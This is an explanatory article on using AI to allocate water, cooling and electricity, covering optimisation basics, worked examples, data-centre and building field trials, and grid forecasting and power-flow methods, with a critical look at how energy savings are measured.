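# AI for allocating natural resources and managing energy: what it achieves and how bad incentives make it harmful

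## What it means to let an AI allocate a resource

Allocating a resource means dividing something scarce, such as river water, electricity or cooling capacity, among competing uses. People have long done this by custom, law, price or the judgement of the engineer on shift. Companies and public bodies now give parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). Programs forecast the weather for farmers and grid operators, control the pumps and fans in cooling plants, and submit offers to electricity markets for battery operators. Each program solves an optimisation problem or helps someone else solve one.

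The idea is much older than AI. In 1938 the Soviet Plywood Trust's laboratory asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to distribute raw materials to maximise output. According to Econlib, he saw that this meant maximising a linear function subject to many constraints, and he developed the technique now called linear programming. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) reported that computers rapidly solved such problems with thousands of constraints. He was less satisfied with the rest of the work, including finding the data, choosing the objective, and getting people to carry out the plan.

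### The parts of the problem

In an allocation problem, the decisions are the quantities that the allocator can set, such as how much water goes to each field or how fast a compressor runs. The objective function is the quantity to maximize or minimize, such as profit or electricity use. Constraints limit which decisions are allowed. The allocator also needs a forecast of what each decision will cause, because it acts now and the crop or the room temperature responds later.

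Someone has to choose the decision variables and the objective before any program can run, and these choices are less technical than they look. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, point out that writing down a decision variable takes for granted who is in control and leaves aside whether they should be. An objective with several goals also needs a weight for each one.

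Constraints come in a hard and a soft form. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the difference for a house with a heat pump, where the aim is to use little electricity while the temperature stays within a comfortable band. With a hard constraint, the controller (a system that sets equipment directly) minimises electricity use and may not leave the band at all. With a soft constraint, it minimises

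electricity use + w × (violation of the band),

where w is a weight that the designer picks. The hard version may have no solution. If the house starts the day too cold, no setting of the heat pump can bring it into the band at once, and the designer has to say separately what should happen then. The soft version always has a solution, but every value of w gives a different balance between electricity and comfort.

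The violation can be measured in kelvin-hours, where one degree outside the band for one hour counts as one. This measure is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people want, which is to be comfortable.

Much equipment runs on fixed rules, as a household thermostat does. Two prominent methods that are more advanced are model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL). MPC uses a model of the plant to plan ahead, carries out the first step of the plan, and then plans again. In the heat-pump study, the MPC controller plans the next 24 hours in 96 steps, carries out the first, and makes a new plan fifteen minutes later. RL trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. For the same house, the reward under the soft formulation is the negative of the sum above.

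Reinforcement learning (RL) is meant to spare engineers the work of modelling each building. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) doubt that it often does, since most proposed versions train first in a detailed simulator that somebody has to build. If the system trains in the real house instead, the occupants have to live with its errors while it learns. The researchers also describe the boundary between RL and model predictive control as blurry, because some RL systems learn a model and plan with it. With either method, someone still has to specify the objective.

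### Forecasting, advising, controlling, bidding

AI can enter an allocation problem at different points, and the arrangements differ mainly in who, or what, takes the final decision.

A forecasting program supplies an estimate and leaves the decision to others. For example, the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, calls accurate weather forecasts essential to running energy systems and credits AI with making them more accurate with less computing. But a forecasting program is designed to minimize error, which doesn't necessarily save energy. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) identifies this as a gap in its own field, where researchers rarely connect the accuracy of a prediction to the energy it saves. The same error in a rainfall forecast may do no harm when a reservoir is half empty and a great deal of harm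 when it is nearly full.

An advising program goes one step further and recommends a decision, which a person may decline. From 2016, Google used such a program to cool its data centres, the buildings that house its servers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the program recommended settings and the managers decided whether to apply them. The operators learned from it, for instance, to spread the cooling load over more machines. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they also found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

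So Google let the program control the equipment directly, a change it announced in August 2018. Every five minutes the program takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The program discards actions for which its estimated confidence is low, then selects the remaining actions that minimise energy use within a set of safety constraints. The plant's local control system checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators can switch the AI off at any time. Google also restricted the program to a narrower operating range than it could have, giving up some possible savings for reliability.

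Bidding works differently because no single program or person sets the allocation. An autobidder is software that writes and submits market offers for a battery or power plant. For a large battery connected to the grid, it chooses the prices at which the battery will buy power to charge and later sell it. In a simple market, the operator collects everyone's offers and accepts the cheapest ones that together meet demand. The autobidder's objective is the owner's profit, and it has to forecast prices, which depend partly on rivals' offers. Pursuing profit often benefits the public too, though nothing in the objective guarantees it. A battery that buys power when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive moves power from hours when it is plentiful to hours when it is scarce.

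### Two farms and a wetland

Water is convenient for a worked example because economists and engineers have treated its allocation as an optimisation problem for decades. *Hydro-economic models* (Harou, Pulido-Velazquez and colleagues, 2009) reviews more than 80 such efforts from 23 countries. The central idea is that a farm or a city benefits from each extra unit of water, but less than from the unit before, rather than requiring a fixed amount. For irrigation, modellers often write this benefit as a quadratic equation. The numbers below are invented.

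A river authority has 100 units of water to divide between two farms. Farm A gets a benefit of 20a − 0.1a² from a units, and farm B gets 14b − 0.1b² from b units. The marginal value, meaning the worth of one more unit, is therefore 20 − 0.2a on farm A and 14 − 0.2b on farm B. As long as the two differ, the authority can raise the total by moving water to the farm where the marginal value is higher, so at the best division they must be equal:

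20 − 0.2a = 14 − 0.2b, with a + b = 100.

The solution is 65 units for A and 35 for B, worth 1,245 in all. The last unit is worth 7 on either farm, so the authority would gain roughly 7 from one extra unit of river water. Economists call this gain the shadow price of the water.

Suppose the river also feeds a wetland, where w units of water are worth 10w − 0.1w² to the people who fish there and those it protects from floods. The wetland's first unit is worth 10, more than the 7 that the farms get from their last unit. Setting all three marginal values equal gives the other two users 60 and 30 units and the wetland 10, with a shadow price of 8.

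| Objective | Water to A, B, wetland | Value to A | Value to B | Value of wetland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms only | 65, 35, 0 | 877.5 | 367.5 | 0 | 1,245 |
| Farms and wetland | 60, 30, 10 | 840 | 330 | 90 | 1,260 |

The total rises by 15, although the farms together get 75 less. The first answer, 65 and 35, was correct for the objective the authority wrote down. A faster computer or a better rainfall forecast would give the same answer and still leave nothing for the wetland. The loss to the people who depend on the wetland is an externality, a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the decision.

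Putting a money value on a wetland is difficult and often controversial, and Harou and colleagues note that modellers can set a minimum flow as a constraint instead. *Hydro-economic modeling of water resources management* (Ortiz Partida, 2023) lists the growing recognition of environmental water demand among the reasons for newer models. In the example, a minimum flow of 10 units for the wetland gives the same division as the full objective. A minimum of 20 would reduce the total to 1,245, no better than leaving the wetland dry.

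A floor also has a weakness that Laufer and colleagues describe for constraints in general. Solutions tend to sit right on a constraint, because it gives no reason to do more than the minimum. In a wet year with 150 units, a program with a floor of 10 for the wetland and no wetland in its objective would send 10 units to the wetland and 140 to the farms. The last unit sent to the farms would be worth 3, while one more unit in the wetland would be worth 8.

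If the floor is soft, the wetland's share depends on the penalty. Suppose the authority deducts a fixed amount for each unit the wetland falls short of 10. At a penalty below 7 the wetland gets nothing, since the water is always worth more on the farms. At 7.5 it gets 5 units, and at 8 or above it gets all 10. Liebeskind and colleagues use the same principle in their heating controller. Once the penalty weight passes a threshold that depends on the problem, the soft constraint gives the same answer as the hard one, provided the hard one has an answer.

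All of this assumes a single authority that controls the water and knows what it is worth to everyone. Without that control, if each farmer could pump freely from a shared aquifer at no cost, each would pump until another unit was worth nothing to them. Farmer A would stop at 100 units and farmer B at 70, so together they would try to draw 170 units from a stock of 100. The aquifer is a common-pool resource, which means that many people can draw on it and whatever one person takes is no longer available to the others.

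If the authority doesn't know what water is worth to each farmer, it has to ask them. If farmer B claims that the first unit is worth 18 to him when it is really worth 14, the program will divide the water 55 to 45. Farmer B is then 60 better off, and the true total value falls by 20. This is the principal–agent problem, in which a party acting for another, or reporting to it, has different interests and cannot be fully observed. Kantorovich encountered it in Soviet planning. He wanted indices and incentives that would make decisions profitable for the local enterprise when they were profitable for the whole economy, and he thought success depended on whether people had a personal interest in giving complete and correct information.

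### What a claim of success has to answer

How much an AI system improves the use of a resource depends on the baseline, which is an estimate of what would have been used or done without the system. Suppose the authority adopts the 65–35 division. If it used to split the water equally, the old total was 1,200 and the gain is just under 4 per cent. If historical rights gave 40 units to A and 60 to B, the old total was 1,120 and the same plan is an improvement of 11 per cent. Real studies also use different baselines. Gamble and Gao compare Google's cooling with the plant's own record before AI control, while Mulayim and colleagues compare their controllers with a thermostat held at a constant setting, and one earlier house trial that they list used a simulated baseline. The IEA's sector-wide savings for 2035 come from a scenario in which many of the present barriers to adoption are gone, so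 they are not measurements against any baseline.

An AI that allocates a resource may also change how much of it people use in total. In the example, total use cannot change because the river supplies only 100 units. Few resources have such a firm limit, and a system that makes each unit of cooling or travel cheaper may lead people to use more of it. In *Ask not what AI will do*, an essay for the London School of Economics, Dugoua gives the example of self-driving cars that draw passengers away from public transport, and notes that oil and gas companies already use AI to extract more. Google's measure, energy per ton of cooling, is a ratio, so it can fall while the electricity bill rises.

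Moving from an equal split to 65 and 35 adds 45 to the total, but farmer A gains 127.5 while farmer B loses 82.5. Harou and colleagues distinguish two meanings of efficiency that are easy to confuse here. An allocation may be efficient because nobody can gain more without somebody else losing, or because it has the largest total, whoever receives it. Farmer A could compensate farmer B and still come out ahead, but nothing in the objective requires him to. Adding the wetland then leaves each farmer 37.5 worse off, so both would have reason to vote against the plan with the highest total.

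## Energy savings in buildings and data centres, and how they are measured

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning produce about 15 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and cost on the order of $1 trillion a year. These estimates come from *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), a review of tests on real equipment. Of the 2,892 papers it counted on model predictive control and reinforcement learning for buildings, only 4 per cent report a field demonstration.

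Even a good field test has to estimate its baseline, because no meter can record what the same building would have used on the same days under its old controller. Most of the disagreement about savings comes from how researchers make that estimate.

### Google's cooling system

In 2016 Google announced that machine learning from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had reduced the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40 per cent. The engineers trained a group of neural networks on past readings of temperatures, power and pump speeds to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy used by its computers. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the program would not recommend settings that broke the plant's operating limits.

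The 40 per cent cut applies only to cooling energy. Google equated it with a 15 per cent cut in PUE overhead, which is all the energy the building uses beyond what its computers use. Suppose the overhead is 10 units for every 100 the computers use. The 15 per cent cut lowers the overhead to 8.5 units, so the building's total falls by 1.4 per cent, from 110 to 108.5.

As evidence, Google published a graph of what it called a typical day of testing at a live data centre, with the recommendations switched on and later off again. Comparing the same plant with the system on and off is a sensible test, but we can't infer much about a year's savings from one day that the company picked.

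The version that Google announced in 2018 controlled the plant directly. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, including the confidence estimates and the second check by the plant's own control system. Several others handle failures. The system continuously monitors itself for broken safety constraints. If it finds one, it automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid jolting the equipment. The ordinary rules remain available as a backup whenever the plant leaves AI control.

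Gamble and Gao reported an improvement of 12 per cent when direct control began and around 30 per cent nine months later. They attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. That may well be right, but they compared the results with the sites' historical performance, so the figures also include the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the weather or the load.

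Google measured both savings itself and mentioned no outside check in either announcement. Readers cannot add the two figures together, because the 2016 figure compares cooling energy with the recommendations on and off, while the 2018 figure compares energy per ton of cooling with that of an earlier period.

### Alternate days in two cooling plants

A much better test came from the same company four years later. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a provider of building management systems. One site was a university plant that cools several campus buildings, and the other was a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, the program controlled the chiller plant, which cools the water used to carry heat out of the rooms.

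The researchers call their method reinforcement learning (RL) and say it resembles the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed RL without a public primary source, and counts the two Trane trials instead.

The program works from 50 sensor readings. Every five minutes it generates 100,000 candidate settings that respect the plant's 59 fixed limits. A group of neural networks then predicts each candidate's energy use, along with 24 other quantities that have to stay within bounds. Where their predictions differ, the program treats the result as uncertain and leaves a wider margin. It discards the candidates that would probably break a bound and usually picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally it tries a less certain option to learn from it. The networks retrain every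 day on the new data.

The plant's old rules had kept many settings the same throughout the historical record, so the networks often learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from conditions alone. Such a model can have a small average error and still be useless for control, because it predicts the same energy use whatever settings are chosen. The engineers caught the problem by checking whether the predictions moved in the direction physics would suggest when a setting changed.

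In the trial, the AI and Trane's rules alternated daily for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover because the state in which one controller left the plant could affect the other's results. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use site, and stayed within the bounds about as often as the rules did.

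Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder. The towers then use more power, but they supply colder water to the chillers, which reduces the chillers' power use by a larger amount. One of Google's operators had noticed something similar in the data centres, where the AI learned to produce colder water than usual in winter.

Luo and colleagues expect larger savings elsewhere because Trane tuned its rules before the trial, which made them harder to beat than the rules in an average plant. But the AI did best in cool weather and at light loads. In hot weather the machines run close to full capacity, so the AI has fewer choices to make. The trials took place in the milder part of the year, so a full year in a hot climate could well show smaller savings. The engineers also kept fixing the software during the trials, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement over time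 came from learning.

### Cooler rooms in an Indiana house

A controller in a chiller plant can save energy by producing the same cooling more efficiently. In a house, a controller can also save energy by letting the rooms get cold, so a careful study has to separate those savings from gains in efficiency.

Mulayim and colleagues tried to do this in an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana, heated by a heat pump with electric backup. They had found only four earlier published field tests of RL in homes, totalling 43 days. They ran an MPC controller and a model-based RL controller for about a month each. After allowing for the weather, MPC used 18.1 per cent less electricity for heating than a constant thermostat setting, and RL used 20.9 per cent less. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these savings are wide, from 4.4 to 30.9 per cent for MPC and from 2.6 to 38.3 per cent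 for RL, and they overlap almost entirely, so the trial doesn't show that either method saves more energy than the other.

Indoor temperature averaged 19.9 °C under the ordinary thermostat, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under RL. When the researchers adjusted for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, to avoid crediting either controller for colder rooms, the saving fell to 11.3 per cent for MPC (interval 7.3 to 15.2) and 8.0 per cent for RL (interval 4.1 to 11.9). These adjusted estimates are also more precise than the unadjusted ones.

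The occupants reported discomfort three times during the RL month. In two of those cases the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had asked for at that hour. A standard formula predicts that 14 per cent of people would be dissatisfied with the temperatures under RL, compared with 10 per cent under MPC and 7 per cent under the thermostat. The designer chooses how much warmth to trade for electricity by setting the comfort penalty or limit.

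Each controller's result is based on 23 usable days from different winters, early 2023 for MPC and early 2025 for RL. The RL controller's model of the house also developed some errors, and by the end of the month it implied that sunshine cools the rooms. The controller still saved energy, probably because the rest of the model kept its decisions within a sensible range.

### What the design of a test does to the result

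Khabbazi and colleagues collected 104 papers with 206 separate tests, 52 in homes and 154 in commercial buildings. They found that the way researchers ran a test affected the reported saving, in the same direction each time. The table gives average energy savings in three pairs of rows, with longer tests counting for more. The second pair uses only tests with a measured baseline, and the third uses only those that also controlled a whole building or a large part of one.

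| How researchers ran the test | Homes | Commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Measured baseline | 23% | 17% |
| Simulated baseline | 34% | 23% |
| Whole building controlled | 23% | 13% |
| Part of a building controlled | 25% | 27% |
| Seven days or longer | 22% | 15% |
| Under seven days | 57% | 41% |

A simulated baseline comes from a computer model of the building under its old controller. Such models often have errors of 10 to 20 per cent, about as large as the savings being measured. They also have settings that researchers must adjust by hand. The reviewers point out that pressure to publish impressive results could unconsciously bias these adjustments.

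Short tests may overstate savings because walls, floors and furniture store heat. When a new heating controller lets the rooms cool down, the walls release heat into the air and the heater uses less energy for a while. If the test ends after three days, the energy used to warm the walls up again is counted against the old controller. The effect fades within days, so it hardly matters in a month-long test. The reviewers offer this explanation as a conjecture. The short-test averages of 57 and 41 per cent rest on only four tests in homes and four in commercial buildings, so they deserve little weight as estimates.

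After these filters and the removal of tests with incomplete reporting, 53 tests remained, from 29 per cent of the papers. Energy savings averaged 22 per cent in homes and 15 per cent in commercial buildings. Cost savings, which fewer tests reported, averaged 16 and 13 per cent respectively. Energy savings in individual tests ranged from slightly below zero to 60 per cent. Only 9 per cent of all the papers gave a confidence interval, so for most of them readers cannot tell whether the result was due to chance.

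None of the filters accounts for comfort. If other homes resembled the one in Indiana, some of the 22 per cent came from cooler rooms. The published results may also be biased, because a team whose controller saved nothing has less reason to write it up, and filtering published papers cannot remove that bias.

### Heat from the room next door

Among the comparisons backed by a reasonable number of tests, the largest gap in savings is between commercial buildings that were wholly controlled (13 per cent) and those that were partly controlled (27 per cent). *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) explains how heat flowing in from neighbouring rooms can produce such a gap. Of the 80 commercial papers in the earlier review, 46 reported tests that controlled only part of the building, and none of those 46 explicitly corrected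 for this heat.

The mechanism is simple. Suppose a controller operates one room in winter and lets it cool by one degree, while the rest of the building stays at its usual temperature. Write α₁₀ for the heat that flows between the room and the outdoors for each degree of difference, and α₁₂ for the heat that flows between the room and the rest of the building. Then:

- the room needs α₁₀ + α₁₂ less heating,
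- the rest of the building needs α₁₂ more,
- the building as a whole saves α₁₀.

A researcher who meters only the room reports a saving of α₁₀ + α₁₂, but the true saving is α₁₀. The overstatement is α₁₂, or α₁₂/α₁₀ as a fraction of the true saving. A room with no outside wall has an α₁₀ of zero, so running it cooler saves no energy overall, because heating the neighbouring rooms takes as much extra energy as the room appears to save.

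The theorem that Khabbazi and Kircher prove covers any number of rooms and costs that change over time. If a researcher counts savings only in the controlled rooms, the overstatement is

Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ∫ aⱼ(t) (Tᵢ(t) − T̃ᵢ(t)) dt,

where i runs over the controlled rooms and j over the others, aⱼ is the cost of a unit of heat in room j, Tᵢ is the usual temperature of room i, and T̃ᵢ is its temperature under the new controller. In words, one takes every pair of a controlled room and an uncontrolled neighbour, works out the extra heat that crosses the wall between them, and prices it at what the neighbour pays.

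The example simulates a small building during five very cold days in December 2022. The new controller operates a quarter of the floor area and may let the temperature there drift by one or two degrees. That quarter has equal areas of outside and inside wall, but the outside walls have twice the insulation. As a result, α₁₀ is 45 watts per degree and α₁₂ is 90, so the formula predicts an overstatement of 200 per cent.

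| Heating cost over five days | Usual control | New controller | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled quarter | $10.17 | $8.34 | $1.83 |
| Rest of the building | $30.49 | $31.70 | −$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | $0.62 |

Measuring only the controlled quarter would show a saving of $1.83, or 18 per cent. The building's owner would actually save $0.62, which is 1.5 per cent of the whole bill, or 6 per cent of what the controlled quarter used to cost. The first figure overstates the owner's saving by 195 per cent. This differs slightly from the prediction because the simple ratio is exact only when the cost of heat changes slowly.

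I̶t would be wrong to divide all 46 results by three.

The size of the error depends on how well the walls between zones insulate, and several trials kept in the earlier review covered most of a large building where that insulation was good. The theorem also assumes that heat flow is proportional to temperature difference and cost is proportional to heating load, so it does not apply to savings in peak demand. Khabbazi and Kircher have not yet tested it in a real building, and they suggest starting with a two-storey house that has the new controller on one floor.

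The error arises when a controller saves energy by changing the temperature of some rooms but not others. The Trane trials are much less prone to this error because the program ran the buildings' cooling plant, and the researchers compared the plant's energy use at similar loads.

### Smart thermostats in ordinary households

Engineers who wanted the controller to work have run most of the tests so far. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when households use the equipment as they like. The researchers took 1,385 California households that had volunteered for a smart thermostat and randomly assigned them either to receive one, installed free of charge, or to keep their old thermostat. They then followed both groups for 18 months, using more than 16 million hourly electricity readings and almost 700,000 daily gas readings.

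Random assignment solves the baseline problem in a way that none of the building trials could. The households without the device had the same weather and prices over the same months, and were similar on average to the households with it.

Engineering forecasts for homes like these predicted savings of 1.3 per cent of total electricity and 4.0 per cent of total gas. In the experiment, electricity use fell by 0.09 per cent and gas use rose by 1.70 per cent, and neither change was statistically significant. The researchers also found almost no savings on particular days, at particular hours, in extreme weather or during alerts about high demand.

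Manual overrides may explain why the predicted savings did not appear. The thermostats' records show that the schedules people programmed were, on average, in line with official advice on saving energy. But households overrode their schedule nearly 1.7 times a day, usually in the direction that used more energy. When Brandon and colleagues compared the control group with only those households that chose efficient settings, they found the savings that engineers had predicted. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, since people who choose efficient settings may differ in other ways. The comparison does show that the forecasts assumed households would choose efficient settings.

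Manufacturers claimed much higher savings than the engineers forecast. Ecobee advertised savings of up to 23 per cent. That figure is a share of heating and cooling costs, so the saving is a smaller percentage of the whole bill. It is also measured against a home kept at one temperature all the time, so a household that already turns the heating down at night has less to gain.

The experiment is a limited test of AI. The devices were programmable thermostats that people could operate remotely and that showed them how their settings compared with a social norm. Unlike the Indiana controllers, they did not plan ahead with a model of the house. A system that reacts to overrides or predicts them might do better, though it would still have to accommodate occupants who want to be warm.

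Later work has looked at using smart thermostats to help households respond to electricity prices that vary over the day. Blonz and colleagues (2025) accept that the thermostats alone may not save energy, but cite research in which automation made households respond more strongly to these prices. They tested this in a randomised experiment with Ecobee. They also note that automation may make people less comfortable, leading them to change their behaviour in ways that undo its effects.

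### How much saving is well supported

The evidence is strongest for large commercial buildings with central equipment and professional operators, where an energy saving of roughly 10 to 15 per cent seems well supported. The two Trane trials and the review's filtered average gave similar figures using different methods, and the Trane trials had a well-tuned baseline. Data centres probably save some energy too, since a similar method worked in the two Trane trials. Google is the only source for the figures of 30 and 40 per cent. Those figures describe cooling efficiency, so data centres' total electricity use may grow even if they are right.

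The average energy saving of 22 per cent in homes comes from 16 tests, and researchers looked after the equipment in most of them. Results from one house in Indiana suggest that the saving is perhaps 10 per cent when rooms are kept equally warm. For an ordinary household that buys a smart thermostat and uses it without researchers' help, the best estimate of the saving is close to zero.

Much of the critical work comes from one group at Purdue University. Kircher is an author of the review, the theorem and the Indiana trial. But the group also builds such controllers, so its suspicion that reported savings are inflated goes against its own interest.

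Whether a saving is worthwhile also depends on its cost, which only 13 of the 104 papers in the review discuss. One commercial project took 239 person-days. Another used $975 of controller hardware, which was expected to pay for itself within 13 months of heating. Costs are harder to recover in homes. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up their controllers in another house would take nine engineer-days for MPC and six for RL. One engineer-day can cost more than $1,000 in the United States, as much as a typical home would save in several years.

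A much simpler controller may be enough for many houses. In *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives*, Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues (2026) simulated a week of summer cooling in a house and compared simple controllers with an ideal one that had a perfect model of the building and perfect forecasts. With a flat electricity price, the ideal controller saved $1.00 over the week compared with a thermostat fixed at 21 °C. The simplest controller, which mainly let the house get warmer while nobody was home, saved $1.15, more than the ideal because it briefly exceeded the comfort limits. When the price varied with the time of day, the simplest controller saved only $0.56, while the ideal one saved $2.35. A version that also used the price forecast and a rough estimate of how fast the house warms up saved $2.03. In this simulation, planning ahead increased savings mainly when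 the price varied.

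## Forecasting and running the electricity grid

Electricity prices vary over the day partly because the plants that run only at busy hours cost more to run than the others. In each region, a grid operator decides which plants run and must keep supply equal to demand at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its standard value of 50 cycles a second in Europe or 60 in North America. If the frequency falls too far, protective equipment disconnects customers or power plants, and a blackout can spread.

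### Which plants to start, and how hard to run them

Some power plants take hours to start, so the operator has to choose in advance which ones will be on, a problem called unit commitment. Suppose the operator needs 100 megawatts (MW) through an evening peak and can start either of two plants. One costs $10,000 to start and $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run, and the other costs $1,000 to start and $50 per MWh. If the peak lasts four hours, the first plant costs $22,000 and the second $21,000. If it lasts six hours, they cost $28,000 and $31,000, so the right choice depends on the forecast. With 100 plants there are about 10³⁰ combinations of on and off for a single hour. No computer can try them all, so the usual programs rule out most combinations without trying them.

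The operator then decides how much each running plant should produce. Finding the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any line is called optimal power flow. This is difficult because power spreads over every available route, so the operator can't send it down a chosen line.

Take an invented grid with one city that needs 150 MW. A cheap plant ($20 per MWh) and an expensive plant ($50 per MWh) each have a line to the city, and a third line joins the two plants. The lines have the same electrical properties, so two-thirds of each plant's output takes the direct line to the city and one-third goes round by way of the other plant. The cheap plant's direct line can carry only 80 MW, while the other two lines have plenty of room. If c is the cheap plant's output and e the expensive plant's, the operator has to

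minimise 20c + 50e, with c + e = 150 and ⅔c + ⅓e ≤ 80.

Running only the cheap plant would cost $3,000 an hour, but it would send 100 MW through a line that can carry only 80 MW. The cheapest split within that limit is 90 MW from the cheap plant and 60 MW from the expensive one, which costs $4,800 an hour. Raising the line's limit by 1 MW would let the cheap plant replace 3 MW from the expensive one, saving $90 an hour. That saving is the line's shadow price, like the shadow price of river water.

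Real grids have thousands of lines, their exact equations are nonlinear, and their voltages must stay within bounds. Operators also plan for the sudden loss of any one line or plant. The small grid above would not meet this requirement, because losing the expensive plant's line to the city would force all 150 MW onto the line rated at 80 MW. Checking every possible loss under many forecasts takes a lot of computing, so a faster method would help most here.

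### Where learned models help

Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine feed into all of these calculations. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* (2026) reports that utilities already use deep learning to forecast load and weather. But AI has also made demand harder to predict. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, covered in ITPro's *Energy providers are flying blind thanks to unpredictable AI data center demands*, three-quarters of utilities reported trouble forecasting demand because data centres are expanding so fast. Some developers request power for data centres that they never build, and a model trained on past consumption can't predict which projects will go ahead.

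A neural network can also approximate the power-flow calculation. Engineers solve many cases with the ordinary method and train the network on the results, and it then estimates the answer to a new case almost instantly. The US Department of Energy is paying for such work through its Genesis Mission, which announced 278 research projects in July 2026, several of them on the grid. According to POWER, a trade magazine, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told the launch meeting that operators examine only a handful of scenarios when there can be billions of plausible ones. He claimed that his group's models work up to a thousand times faster, and that they could cut the time needed to study new data-centre connections from months or years to minutes.

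Utilities run connection studies to check whether the grid can serve a new customer or plant without breaking a limit. Los Angeles Times' *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* (2026) gives figures from a collaboration on such studies between a software company and a large Californian utility. The software computes a year of hourly power flows for more than 100 circuits in under three minutes and writes an engineering report in under 90 seconds. An engineer usually spends six hours on each request, yet the customer waits 30 to 35 days, mostly because engineers have many requests and other duties. So the benefit to customers depends on how much of the engineers' work the software can take over. The figures come from promotional material and measure speed rather than accuracy.

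Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning.

Learned models can also use weather forecasts and sensor readings to estimate, hour by hour, how much power a line can carry. Current heats a wire, making it stretch and sag towards the ground. Operators have traditionally set a fixed limit that is safe on a hot, still day, though wind or cold air would often allow more. In the example, raising the limit from 80 to 90 MW would cut the cost from $4,800 to $3,900 an hour. But if the model's estimate is too high, the line overheats.

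Grid operators can also get more from existing lines by switching some of them off. In the example, disconnecting the congested line would send all the cheap plant's power through the other two lines and cut the cost to $3,000 an hour, but it would leave the city dependent on a single line. Siemens Energy leads a Genesis Mission project that will use AI to find switching options and rank them by risk, technical limits and operators' preferences. The team plans to test its prototype against traditional power-flow methods, and human operators will review every recommendation before acting on it. Like nearly all the Genesis awards, this is a first-phase project, and it is not yet known whether the approach works.

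Control-room staff may also get help from chatbots. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, describes how an operator handles an alarm by thinking of a similar past case, checking a response by study or simulation, and then issuing instructions. The laboratory's assistant, eGridGPT, is meant to help by processing large amounts of information quickly. California's grid operator is trying Genie, a generative system that scans real-time data for developing problems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Data Centre Boom Puts Pressure on Power Grids, AI Offers Solutions*.

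### When a fast answer breaks a limit

As with the minimum flow for the wetland, the best answer is usually exactly at a limit, so a small error in the wrong direction violates that limit. Suppose a neural network proposes 96 MW from the cheap plant and 54 MW from the expensive one, when the optimum is 90 and 60. The congested line would carry 82 MW, 2 MW above its limit. The proposal would cost $4,620 an hour, less than the optimum, so anyone judging it by cost alone would prefer it. A network that estimates each plant's output separately could also propose 96 and 56 MW, a total of 152 MW when demand is 150.

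Engineers can prevent the second error by having the network estimate only the cheap plant's output and subtracting that from 150 to get the other plant's output. They have several remedies for the overloaded line.

- They can run the ordinary power-flow calculation on the proposal. This is much quicker than finding the optimum from scratch, and it shows which lines would be overloaded.
- If the proposal fails, they can look for the nearest answer that respects every limit. Here that is 90 and 60, which is also the cheapest, but in a large grid the nearest permitted answer may cost more than the best one.
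- They can give the proposal to a conventional solver as its starting point. The solver may then finish sooner, and its answer doesn't depend on the network being right.
- They can train the network with a stricter limit. With 77 MW in place of 80, the target becomes 81 and 69. An error of 6 MW then puts 79 MW on the line, which is safe, but the target costs $5,070 an hour, or $270 more than the optimum.

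In connection studies, engineers can use the learned model to screen requests. If its estimates of the flow on an 80 MW line are rarely wrong by more than 2 MW, they might accept requests for which it estimates a flow below 76 MW and recalculate the rest exactly. A false alarm would take some of their time, but a wrongly accepted request could overload a line years later. The average error is a poor measure of that risk, which depends on the largest errors near the limit, especially in conditions that were rare in the training data.

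### Operating results and scenario estimates

Evidence about AI on the grid varies in quality. Some figures come from operating grids, some from simulations, and some from scenarios in which analysts extrapolate from individual cases to a whole industry.

Forecasting is the easiest use of AI here to test in operation. A utility can run its old and new methods for the same day and compare both with what happened, so the baseline problem in building trials hardly arises. It is harder to work out how much a better forecast saved, because that requires estimating which plants would have run under the old one.

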